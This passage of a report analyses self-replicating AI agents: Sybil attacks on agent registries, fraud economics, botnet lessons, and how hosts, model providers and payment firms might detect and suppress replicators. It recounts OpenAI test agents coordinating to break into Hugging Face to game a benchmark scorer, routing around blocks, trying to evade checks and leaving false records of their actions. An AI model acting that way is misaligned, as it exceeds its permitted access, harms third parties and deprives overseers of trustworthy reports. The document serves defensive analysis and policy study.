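compared with 1 when names are permanent. The loss is about 5% if 10% of players leave in each period, and 11% if 20% do. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium does significantly better.

Distrust of newcomers therefore lowers the earnings of honest entrants, and the total loss is larger in populations with high turnover. A growing population of replicators would have a larger share of newcomers than the model, which keeps the number of players constant. Dues also make an honest copy more expensive to set up, because the copy earns less at first.

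The dues have to make an agent give something up for each name it uses. In the example with the $100 fraud, clients could make every new seller work nine periods without pay. A seller that did so and then cheated would average $10 a period, no more than an honest one. But if newcomers only had to wait nine periods, an agent could open a hundred accounts on the same day and have a hundred trusted names nine periods later.

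### Sybil attacks on agent registries

A Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many, can also create the good reviews that newcomers lack. The computer scientist John Douceur named the attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and argued that it is always possible under realistic conditions unless a central authority vouches for identities.

Agents already have a public identity system without a central authority. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. The standard has separate registries for identities, customer feedback, and independent checks of an agent's work. It leaves payment to other systems, such as x402, which lets a program pay for a web service as part of its request.

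Chainlink, which sells blockchain services, claims in *Understanding ERC-8004 Agent Identity in Web3* that the standard reduces spoofing and lets agents verify one another's identity and reputation. The claim about spoofing is plausible, because a digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a particular key. But a signature can't show that the holder is honest, or that two keys belong to different holders. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the standard itself, warns that Sybil attacks can still inflate the reputations of fake agents.

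*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and review on three blockchains from the system's launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
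| Rated agents with no valid reviews after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

In the example, a new name had to cost at least $90 to keep the seller honest, but here a good reputation costs less than six cents. The rules forbid owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can do it from a second wallet. Few reviews include evidence that the reviewer bought anything. An identity is also a token that its owner can sell, so a fraudster could buy an honest agent's record.

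These figures show how easy it is to manipulate the registry, but not how much money anyone has lost. Most registered agents offer no working service, so they have few customers to cheat. Registrations are also a poor measure of how many agents are trading. On Ethereum, 1% of wallets own 58.5% of the agents, and 446 bulk transactions created nearly half of all agents there.

Owners can end up with several identities for one agent without meaning to. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a forum post that proposes an add-on to the standard, describes its author's own agent, which is on three blockchains. The agent has three identities and three reputation scores, and nothing on the ledgers proves that they belong to the same agent.

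### Who answers for an agent and who will deal with it

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't own property, make a contract in its own right or be sued. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that it may also be hard to hold the human founder of a business liable for what its autonomous agents do.

Yang and Zhai (2025) argue in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* that people who delegate decisions to an agent implicitly accept accountability for those decisions. They expect most agents to act for human owners and think agents built for their own survival are unlikely to predominate because such agents have little economic use. This account fits a company's purchasing agent reasonably well, but it is much harder to apply to a tenth-generation copy if earlier generations have rewritten its instructions.

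*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains that few legal systems hold people liable for events they could neither foresee nor prevent. The ordinary law of agency also limits an employer's liability to acts within the authority that the employer gave or appeared to give. If an owner only tells an AI agent to make a million dollars, it is unclear which acts that instruction covers.

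Uncertainty about legal liability already limits what AI agents can do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customer accounts, and that trading partners, insurers and lenders may refuse to deal with an organisation that can't explain who is legally responsible for its agents. One developer has warned investors that it could face claims even if a customer configured or supervised the agent.

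Ordinary sign-up procedures are another obstacle. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) describes an imaginary entrepreneur launching a small online service, who has to open an account with each supplier, enter a credit card number and type in a code sent to his phone. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino work for Fewsats, which builds payment tools for agents, so they have a commercial reason to stress these obstacles. Some of the checks serve a purpose, however, such as the identity checks that banks must make under laws against money laundering.

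A cryptocurrency wallet avoids most of this, because any program can generate a key and receive money. It lets an agent deal with clients who pay in cryptocurrency, but not with the many suppliers and customers who use only banks and cards. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that card payments are fairly easy to cut off, but agents may be able to move to new tokens faster than anyone can shut down the old ones. It suggests that payment companies look for agents among their users and consider stricter identity checks for them.

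Such checks would exclude honest agents more reliably than dishonest ones, because an agent that admits it has no passport fails, while one with a stolen passport may pass. The companies could avoid this by offering honest agents another way to get access, such as an account backed by a human sponsor.

### Prices and wages when workers can be copied

A profitable agent can copy itself and so add a competitor to its market within an hour, whereas people need years to learn a trade that has become more profitable. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino call this "perfect market elasticity", meaning that the supply of agents adjusts instantly to demand. The term is an overstatement, since new agents still need customers and computing power, but copying does remove the delay for training.

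In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson considered an extreme case in which human minds could be copied as software. He argued that if anyone could cheaply copy a willing worker, competition would push wages down towards the cost of running a copy. The same logic applies to AI agents.

If each agent does one job a day, the price of a job falls to the average daily cost of running one agent and replacing it when it is lost, c + m × k. The freelance agent spends $30 a day on model calls, a new copy costs $50, and 15% of copies are lost each day, so the price falls to $37.50.

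Suppose people sell 1,000 simple websites a month for $100 each. Agents then enter the market, the price falls to $37.50, and clients buy 2,500 a month. The original clients save $62,500 a month. If demand rises at a constant rate as the price falls, the additional clients gain about $46,900 a month, because many of them would have paid more than $37.50.

The people who used to make the websites are worse off. If they could earn $60 elsewhere in the time it takes to make a website, they switch jobs and lose $40 per website, or $40,000 a month in total. If they have no better option, they keep making websites for $37.50 each and lose $62,500 a month, the same amount their old clients save. In both cases, clients as a whole gain more than the workers lose, but the market doesn't compensate the workers. The agents gain nothing, since they spend all their income on staying in business and replacing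 agents that stop.

Of every $37.50 of that income, $30 goes to the model's provider to pay for model calls. A provider with few competitors could raise its price and keep much of the clients' gain. If agents multiplied faster than companies could build computers, hardware owners would earn higher rents.

Cheap agents may raise some wages, at least for a time. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson modelled machines that do only a few jobs at first and make the people who do the rest more productive. In his model, human wages rise until machines can replace people in most jobs, after which wages can fall along with the price of computers. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect new kinds of work to appear eventually, but warn of a disruptive transition with lower wages for people whose skills agents can replace.

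Replicators might contribute little to any of this. A company can run a thousand agents without having them copy themselves, and if it loses fewer agents, it can sell the same work for close to $30. Replicators would make the most difference where a few companies keep prices well above cost. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence from German petrol stations that pricing algorithms can keep prices above the competitive level. Independent newcomers could undercut those prices. An agent on stolen hardware could undercut everyone, including replicators that pay their own running costs, because its victims pay for it to run.

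Free entry also gives agents less reason to be honest, because it always brings an agent's expected future profit down to the cost of a copy. At a price of $37.50, an agent makes $7.50 a day and lasts about a week on average, so its expected future profit is $50, the same as the cost of a copy. It would therefore gain by cheating for $100, even if it lost all its future profit as a result.

Clients can correct this only by paying more. If an agent must first do $90 of unpaid work to win their trust, setting up a trusted copy costs $140. The price of a job rises to $51, and an established agent has $140 of future profit to lose, so it no longer gains by cheating for $100. The economist Carl Shapiro described this mechanism for ordinary firms in 1983, arguing that the higher price of reliable goods is a return on the cost of building a reputation.

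### How undetected fraud can close a market

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof showed how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. His main example was used cars. If buyers will pay only what a car of average quality is worth, the owners of good cars stop selling, average quality falls, and buyers offer even less.

Suppose a working website is worth $60 to a client and an honest agent needs $37.50 to make one. A fraudulent agent takes the money and delivers something worthless. If a share f of the agents is fraudulent and clients can't tell which, the average website they buy is worth $60(1 − f) to them.

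| Fraudulent share | Average value to a client | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $60 | Clients gain $22.50 per purchase |
| 20% | $48 | Clients gain $10.50 on average |
| 40% | $36 | Clients won't pay $37.50, so honest agents leave |

The market closes once more than 37.5% of the agents are fraudulent. At 40%, honest agents would make 600 of every 1,000 sales if the market were open, and each of these could have left a client $22.50 better off. The closure therefore prevents $13,500 of possible gains per 1,000 sales. Official fraud losses fall to zero because nobody buys and there are no new frauds to report.

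A market can withstand more fraud when honest work costs less. If the cost of model calls halved, an honest agent would need only $22.50, and clients could tolerate a fraudulent share of up to 62.5%. They can tolerate less fraud if a bad purchase does further damage. If a fake website also exposed $40 worth of customer data, the market would close at a fraudulent share of 22.5% instead of 37.5%.

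Akerlof noted that markets develop defences such as guarantees, brands and licences. A client hiring an agent could have a third party hold the payment until the work passes a test. This protects against missing or obviously broken work, but not against a hidden fault that appears a year later. ERC-8004's registry for independent checks could help with such faults, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it on the main networks by May 2026.

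There is some evidence that trust in agents is falling. In 2025, a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, cited in *Law at the Speed of AI*, found that the share of organisations that trust fully autonomous agents had fallen from 43% to 27% in a year. Errors or disappointing results may explain the fall as well as fraud does. Akerlof's argument applies equally to errors, since a client who receives a broken website loses the money whether or not the agent meant to cheat.

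### When similar agents react alike

Hadfield and Koh point out that prices still reflect what people want when AI agents make buying mistakes, if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Copies of one agent make the same mistakes, so their errors don't cancel out and can move prices.

Suppose 1,000 agents trade an asset, and each has a 1% chance per day of selling in error. If their errors are independent, about ten sell in error on a typical day, and the chance of more than 30 doing so is less than one in a million. If the agents are all copies that misread the same news in the same way, none sell in error on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 do on the remaining day. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but only the copies can cause a crash. Measuring each agent's error rate separately would not distinguish the two groups.

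The usual warning is the flash crash of May 2010, when about $1 trillion of value disappeared from American stock markets within minutes. Most prices recovered the same afternoon. Tomašev and colleagues write that automated trading is thought to explain the crash, while Hadfield and Koh say only that it probably made the crash worse. The trading programs involved were much simpler than today's agents.

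A population of 100,000 self-replicating agents with $50 each holds $5 million. That could wreck the market for a small cryptocurrency token, but it is negligible in the stock market. Copied agents that manage other people's savings are a more serious concern, and they can cause a crash even if they can't replicate themselves.

Tomašev and colleagues also describe "agent traps", which are websites or messages designed to make an agent misbehave or spend its money. Copies of an agent tend to fall for the same trick, so designing a trap would be worth the effort if many identical agents held a lot of money.

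### Proposals for agent markets

Permanent names would solve the problem Friedman and Resnick describe. They propose giving each person one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each community, such as an auction site. A trusted office checks the person's real identity and signs a new name without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Other members can verify that the person has only one name there, but nobody, including the office, can tell whose it is.

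An agent has no body or birth certificate that makes it unique, so Tomašev and colleagues propose linking some accounts to a human being through proof of personhood. One method scans a person's iris, and another relies on people who know and vouch for each other. An agent could still pay people to lend it their identities. Friedman and Resnick recognised this risk but expected most people to refuse, which seems less certain where a small payment is worth several days' wages.

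Copying also lets many agents share one name, which is the opposite of a Sybil attack. A credential is a signed digital statement about the holder of a key, and a copy can inherit the key. Sharing a name could improve behaviour, because fraud by one copy puts the income of all of them at risk. If 100 copies trade under one name and each makes $10 a period, a $100 fraud by one of them endangers $1,000 a period. But if each copy keeps its own income, the fraudulent copy gains $100 while the other 99 bear most of the loss, so shared names work best when the copies also share their money.

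Tomašev and colleagues propose that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as it treats a company. A victim could then claim against the whole group instead of a single agent with no money. But courts would have to decide which agents belong to a group. Copies that separated a year ago and have since edited their files may have no more control over one another than rival firms do.

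Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to make agents accountable. The law could require every agent to be registered to an identifiable person or company that answers for everything the agent does, or it could make agents legal persons with assets that a court can seize. Registration is simpler, but the person or company would have to answer for acts it could not foresee. Legal personhood works only if the agent has enough assets, and an agent that copies itself could leave each copy with almost nothing unless the law required a minimum deposit.

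*The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends holding human sponsors liable at first and moving gradually towards compulsory insurance and deposits that agents forfeit if they do damage. In the earlier example, a deposit of just over $90 would stop a seller from cheating for $100. But it would raise the cost of setting up a copy of a freelance agent from $50 to $140. At a profit of $10 a day, a copy would take 14 days to fund instead of five. The highest loss rate the population could survive would then fall from 20% a day to about 7%, unless the parent gets the deposit back when a copy stops.

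Friedman and Resnick's objection to entry fees, that a fee high enough to deter the rich may exclude the poor, applies here too. Someone must also decide when an agent has forfeited its deposit. Insurance spreads the cost, but an insurer relies on its customers not all having accidents at once. One flaw in a widely copied agent could cause thousands of claims on the same day, so premiums would have to be high or the cover limited.

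How long to keep records is also an open question. With a permanent blacklist, an agent is punished indefinitely for one early mistake and has a reason to change its name. Erasing old records gives newcomers a better chance against established agents, but it also removes evidence of past fraud. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether agents should be able to sell their reputations. For self-replicating agents, this seems unwise unless clients can see that a reputation has been sold, because a good record is weak evidence about its new owner.

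*Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that a vast agent economy closely connected to the human one is emerging by accident. It proposes designing the agent economy deliberately and keeping it partly separate from the human one. Agents could trade in their own currency, and limits on exchanging it for ordinary money would slow the spread of a crash.

An agent economy completely sealed off from the human economy would be useless, and no single actor controls how much the two mix. A replicator would have a strong reason to get around limits on mixing, since it has to pay for servers. If the agent economy's currency could buy computing power only from approved suppliers, those suppliers would in effect set the system's carrying capacity, but agents with outside income could buy computing power elsewhere.

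Within this economy, each person's agent would receive the same budget and bid for shared resources such as computing time. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would prefer another person's bundle of resources to their own. Tomašev and colleagues concede that more capable agents may bid better and that people without agents could lose out. Equal budgets are also vulnerable to Sybil attacks. If 1,000 people share a fixed pool and one of them creates 99 false identities, that person gets 100 of 1,099 shares, or about 9% of the pool instead of 0.1%.

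Oversight would have to work as fast as the trades. In the plan, AI systems watch the market and flag suspicious transactions, automated adjudicators can freeze accounts, and human experts review the hardest cases. If 1% of a million daily transactions were fraudulent, and the monitors caught 95% of these but also flagged 1% of honest ones, they would flag 9,500 frauds and 9,900 honest transactions a day. A freelance agent with $20 left could go bankrupt while waiting for its payment to be released, so fast appeals would matter as much as fast detection. The monitors should also run on different models from the agents they watch, or both may miss the same frauds.

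Tomašev and colleagues recommend trying such markets on a small scale first, for example to manage a university's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. A trial could measure what it costs to obtain a trusted name and how much an agent can gain by cheating once. It would reveal less about agents that never applied to take part, since they would face neither the deposits nor the monitors.

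## Effects on computing infrastructure and the response to them

An agent that never joins a supervised market still needs a computer and a language model. It may rent them, use free ones or take them over, and somebody else often pays part of the cost. Because the agent needs these resources, hosting companies, model providers, payment companies and device makers have a chance to stop it.

### What replicators would use up

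A scaffold-only replicator needs a small server and a supply of model calls, so it puts little strain on the internet as a whole. Model providers already handle tens of trillions of tokens a day, according to eggsyntax. If 100,000 agents each used a million tokens a day, they would add 100 billion, or at most 1% of the current total. Providers could easily serve that many agents and could easily overlook them.

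Free computing services would suffer early. Docker, a company whose tools package software, ended free automatic builds in 2021 because cryptocurrency miners were abusing them. If agents opened thousands of free hosting accounts, other companies might also end free services that students and hobbyists rely on.

Replicators that carry their model weights use far more bandwidth than scaffold-only agents. A botnet the size of Kimwolf could hold an estimated 133,000 copies of a small model. Sending 18 gigabytes to each copy would take about 2.4 million gigabytes, whereas the same number of scaffold-only agents could copy their files with less than 7 gigabytes in total. If owners removed 16% of the copies a day, as internet providers did with Mirai, replacing them would take another 380,000 gigabytes a day.

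Victims of stolen computing power can lose much more than the thief gains. In cryptojacking, criminals use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Sysdig, a cloud security company, estimated in 2022 that one group had mined about $8,100 worth and left its victims with more than $430,000 in cloud bills. A replicator can run its model directly on a stolen server without first turning the computing power into money. The victim's bill would be the same, but the server would be worth more to the replicator than to a miner.

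Agents would also take up the time of people who maintain shared software. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind the widely used program curl, wrote in *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025) that about 20% of the security reports it received that year were worthless AI-generated text, and only about 5% of all reports described real flaws. The project paid for valid reports, which gave people a reason to send doubtful ones. An agent looking for income would have the same reason. If three people each spend an hour checking a report, a thousand agents that each send one bad report a year would take up 3,000 hours, nearly the full working time of two people.

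### Lessons from botnets

The Kimwolf botnet included more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025, according to Cybernews, which shows how many badly secured devices are available. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that on 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had taken over more than three million devices such as routers and web cameras. The four botnets had launched more than 300,000 attacks that flood a target with traffic, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*. Their operators also sold access to the infected devices, so an agent with money might not have to break into any devices itself.

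The authorities seized internet domains and virtual servers that the operators used to run the botnets. This works well when the hijacked devices receive commands from a central point. Replicators may have no such point, because each copy can decide for itself what to do. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic expects this to make them hard to shut down. Palisade researchers who tested replication told Euronews (2026) that shutting down one infected computer isn't enough if working copies already exist elsewhere.

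Even a botnet with central servers can return, as Emotet did within a year of its 2021 takedown. Replicators might recover much faster. If defenders remove 99% of 10,000 copies in one day and the remaining 100 double every four days, the population will be back to 10,000 in less than four weeks.

A reasoning agent can cope with unfamiliar devices, switch to another model when a provider refuses its calls, and change its plans after a failed attempt. A commenter under *Personality Self-Replicators* adds that it could predict threats and adapt before they arrive, which biological evolution can't do.

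The size of a capable model takes away much of this advantage. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic, experts told Live Science. Splitting a model between small devices also makes it less reliable. Anthropic's researchers needed 15 TV boxes to run one model, while an ordinary bot needs only one device. If each box has a 1% chance of going offline on a given day, a copy that needs all 15 has a 14% chance of stopping that day. It could keep spare boxes ready, but then the same number of devices would support fewer copies.

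### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing organised an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation and ran them with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability.

The two detailed accounts are in OpenAI's technical report and in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

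Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from those 198. Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared service that supplied software packages and turned the service into a message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

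The agents attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score, not to obtain money or servers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions. The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's production system and downloaded four private code repositories. They also spent much of their effort trying to evade a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had never set up such a check.

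The agents divided up this work to a surprising degree. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Agents also developed conventions for claiming, vetoing and stopping jobs. Some risked ruining their own scores to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. But the group sometimes broke down into conflict, and by 13 July it had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

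The incident is evidence of large-scale coordination, but not of a self-sustaining population. OpenAI started the agents and paid for their computing, and many new members joined the message board after OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. Neither account describes agents that set up and paid for further copies of themselves. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the runs ended for reasons the investigators don't know, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The agents recruited others that were already running, which counts as growth in Crawley and Tanaka's broader model, but they could recruit only as many as OpenAI had launched.

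On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in the shared service. Replicators could leave similar material behind. If a defender stopped every running copy but left their files in place, later agents could break in much more easily.

OpenAI had several chances to react earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises:

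- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, heavy agent activity made the shared service unavailable. OpenAI took it offline the next day and blocked the routes it had found, then resumed the tests on 7 July.
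- On 8 July, agents set up a new message board by a different route.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

The two accounts differ on how much investigators can trust the logs. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, though the tests were small. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. The two findings may concern different records, but any defender who relies on an agent's own account of its actions should keep a separate record.

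Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop everything because it controlled the hardware, the model and the accounts. It shut down the models' workloads, secured their weights and, by 25 July, had ended all training and use of the main model involved. If self-replicating agents were at large, different companies would control the hardware, the models and the accounts, and some agents would run on machines that no company monitors.

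### What hosting companies can see

A hosting company can see new accounts, new servers and network traffic. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosts plan how to detect servers that frequently call language models and watch them for dangerous behaviour. But chatbots, programming assistants and many ordinary websites also call models frequently, and companies routinely use software to set up new servers when demand rises.

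Hosts can reduce false alarms by combining different signals. Suppose a million servers frequently call language models and 1,000 of them run replicators. A test that detects 90% of replicators and wrongly flags 2% of the other servers produces 900 correct alarms and about 20,000 false ones. If the host acts only when a second, independent test of the same accuracy also flags the server, it finds 810 replicators with about 400 false alarms. The improvement is smaller if the same lawful customers tend to trigger both tests, as a company that runs many agents of its own might.

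The host could suspend a suspicious server and ask its owner to explain its activity. A responsible owner would normally reply, but an agent with an email account can also write a plausible reply. If the server has no ordinary host, as on a decentralised network, there may be nobody who can suspend it.

### What model providers can see

The model provider is best placed to detect a scaffold-only replicator, because the agent has to send the provider text before every action. That text may include the agent's personality files, plans and instructions for making copies. Providers can also look for accounts that seem to involve no person, but scheduled business software fits that description too, and an agent can disguise its calls. If all the copies include the same unusual passage, a provider that knows the passage can find them easily, but discovering the passage among trillions of tokens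 is much harder.

OpenAI found that the safeguards it uses in ChatGPT, which consist of instructions and supporting software, could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Such safeguards protect the provider's own service, but a person who runs an open-weight model can leave them out.

Open-weight models make it harder for providers to stop an agent. An agent that runs the model itself has no provider to cut it off. An agent that pays somebody else to run an open-weight model can choose from many companies, and only one has to miss it. If each company had an 80% chance of detecting the agent, independently of the others, the chance that at least one missed it would be 49% with three companies offering a good enough model and almost 99% with twenty. Shared warnings between companies would reduce this risk, but nobody can recall weights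 that people have already downloaded.

### What payment companies can see

Payment companies can trace who pays whom, which may show that seemingly unrelated servers are linked. If a thousand accounts draw on one wallet, they probably don't all belong to separate customers. But a single business may pay for a thousand servers, and automatic payments are normal for any subscription.

Cryptocurrency is harder to cut off than card payments, but transfers usually leave a public record. A commenter under *Personality Self-Replicators* thinks an agent would find it very difficult to launder the money. Another commenter, who runs an identity service for agents, considers a wallet's age a strong signal, since a person can create 99 addresses in 30 seconds but can't backdate them. Relying on wallet age would also disadvantage every honest newcomer, as would stricter identity checks.

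Cutting off payments works best against agents that rent their computers, because an agent running an open-weight model on stolen hardware can keep operating without money.

### What device makers can do

The makers of home devices can close flaws before an agent arrives by giving each device its own password, switching off remote access that owners don't need and sending out security updates. These measures reduce the carrying capacity of the niche instead of removing agents one by one. If half of the devices become unusable to replicators, the niche supports about half as many copies, however good those copies are at hiding.

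Makers often can't see what a device does after selling it. Internet providers can see its traffic, but downloading 18 gigabytes looks much like watching a few hours of high-resolution video. The owner may notice only that the device is slow. Because the main victims of a botnet are usually other people, neither the owner nor the maker of a cheap device has much reason to pay for better security. Governments could require updates for new devices, but old ones without an update system would remain vulnerable until people threw them away.

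### Acting together

The action against Kimwolf shows that companies with different roles can cooperate. The Hacker News' *Global DDoS Attacks* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, DigitalOcean, Cloudflare, Google and PayPal among those that assisted the investigators. Between them, these companies host servers, carry traffic and handle payments, so each could see a different part of the operation.

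Responding quickly enough is difficult. OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face worker to having administrator access in several systems in under 13 hours, much faster than most companies could agree on a response. OpenAI now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Automatic shutdown is easiest to justify inside one company, which bears the consequences of its own false alarms. Automatically disconnecting other people's servers would require a fast way for the owners to appeal.

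Governments would also need to know who or what was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue agents. The participants needed to attribute the attack reliably before they could shape an international response. If a government mistook replicators for a foreign state's weapon, it might retaliate against people who had nothing to do with the attack.

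### Whether incomplete suppression makes matters worse

The LessWrong commenter who expected replicators to be mostly good trading partners also argued that a half-finished effort to suppress them is about the worst possible response. If defenders remove some agents but not all, the survivors will be those that best resist the defence, much as an unfinished course of antibiotics can leave resistant bacteria. The commenter concluded that defenders shouldn't use a measure unless they are reasonably sure it will remove every replicator in a niche.

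Such resistance is a real risk when agents differ in ways that affect their survival, copies inherit those differences, and the survivors have room to recover. Suppose a niche holds 10,000 agents, 1% of which resist a particular measure. The measure removes 99% of the others and leaves 199 agents, about half of them resistant. At a growth rate of 5% a day, the population fills the niche again in about 80 days. A second use of the measure removes only half the agents, and the population recovers in two weeks. By the third use, nearly all the agents are resistant, so the measure removes very few of them.

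But this doesn't make the measure worse than doing nothing. During the first 80 days, the niche holds about 2,500 agents on average instead of 10,000, so the agents do roughly a quarter of the damage they would have done otherwise. After that, defenders face 10,000 agents with or without the measure, though with it the agents are resistant. Suppression is worse than doing nothing only if the resistant agents do more harm than the ones they replace, or if defenders use up a measure that would have worked better later.

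A temporary fall in numbers can also let defenders remove the remaining agents. In the earlier example of a security team that can remove 50 agents a day, a population growing 5% a day has a critical size of 1,000. The measure reduces the population from 10,000 to 199, and the team can then remove the rest within five days if its own methods work on resistant agents. If the team does nothing, the population passes 1,000 again after about 33 days. A partial measure is therefore much more useful if defenders have people ready to follow it up.

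Using several measures at once makes resistance less likely. Suppose that a host and a model provider each have a measure that 1% of agents resist, and that resistance to one is independent of resistance to the other. Only about one agent in 10,000 then resists both. If the host and the provider act on the same day, about four agents survive in total instead of 199. If they act months apart, the population can adapt to the first measure before it faces the second.

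Agents differ from bacteria in two ways that complicate the analogy. An agent can read about a defence and rewrite its own files, so resistance can appear even if no agent had it at the start, which strengthens the commenter's case. However, a software update can permanently close a flaw to every kind of agent, and people have no equally direct way to make a bacterial infection impossible. Agents may then look for other flaws, but the device is still safer than it was.

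eggsyntax agreed with the commenter where evolution is already under way, but thought the problem would matter less if there were only a few replicators with little variation. That is also when removing all of them is most realistic. If defenders waited until they could guarantee complete success, they might lose this opportunity.

Agents can quickly get around an incomplete measure. OpenAI took the shared service offline on 5 July and blocked the known routes, but agents had a new message board three days later. According to OpenAI, the agents ran on a model that had trained while an earlier message board was available, so they were probably already inclined to look for one. The episode isn't evidence that the measure selected for resistant agents, because no surviving agents had inherited an advantage from it.

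Another commenter thought weak early defences might be useful because a visible failure would alarm the public. eggsyntax objected that a warning loses its value if people learn that someone could have prevented the harm and chose not to.

### Defensive agents

Since anyone can start a replicator, defenders could release their own to fight harmful ones. Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, considers AI tools of this general kind in a 2025 paper on stopping a rogue AI that has spread around the world. Vermeer also examines shutting down the global internet and setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, which would do far more damage than most replicators could. According to iTiger's account of the paper, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?*, a superior rogue AI might outmanoeuvre self-replicating programs that compete with it for computing power. Tools that hunt it down would need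 a dangerous amount of autonomy.

eggsyntax raises an economic objection, that defensive agents spend resources on a useful job while their rivals can spend everything on survival and copying. Suppose both kinds make $10 a day, a copy costs $50 and 15% of agents are lost each day. A rival that puts all its profit into copies grows in number by 5% a day. A defensive agent that spends $4 a day looking for rogue agents has only $6 left for copying, so its population shrinks by 3% a day.

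This objection applies to defensive agents that have to support themselves, but people could pay them, as a commenter suggested, while cutting off money to the other agents. A subsidy of $5 a day per agent would let the defensive population grow by 7% a day, at a cost of $5,000 a day for 1,000 agents. Better still, a security company could start as many defensive agents as it needs from a file its staff have checked. These agents wouldn't need to copy themselves, so they wouldn't have to win an evolutionary competition.

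Copying defensive agents centrally also reduces the risk that they change for the worse. If they could edit and copy themselves, selection would favour those that neglected their work in order to spread. eggsyntax compares this to leukaemia, a cancer of the immune system's own cells, and thinks that letting defensive agents reproduce is probably a bad idea.

Defenders also have to recognise one another. eggsyntax suggests that trusted organisations give them digitally signed credentials that expire after a fixed time, and that agents shut down when their credentials expire. A thief or corrupted agent could misuse a weekly credential for up to a week. Daily credentials would limit this to a day, but an outage at the organisation that renews them could disable every honest defender within a day. A corrupted agent might also ignore the shutdown rule, so hosts and model providers would have to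 check the credentials themselves.

Even defensive agents that follow their instructions could fight one another, as copies of the same model did when Anthropic gave them conflicting orders in an experiment. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that Anthropic designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it had already seen in real use. Two companies' security agents might mistake each other for intruders on a server they are both protecting.

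Agents that search only their owner's systems for flaws are safer, because they need no authority over anyone else's computers and don't have to replicate. OpenAI recommends that organisations use them continuously. A large company can afford such agents, but the owner of a $55 TV box probably won't buy one, so protecting such devices still depends on their makers and on internet providers.
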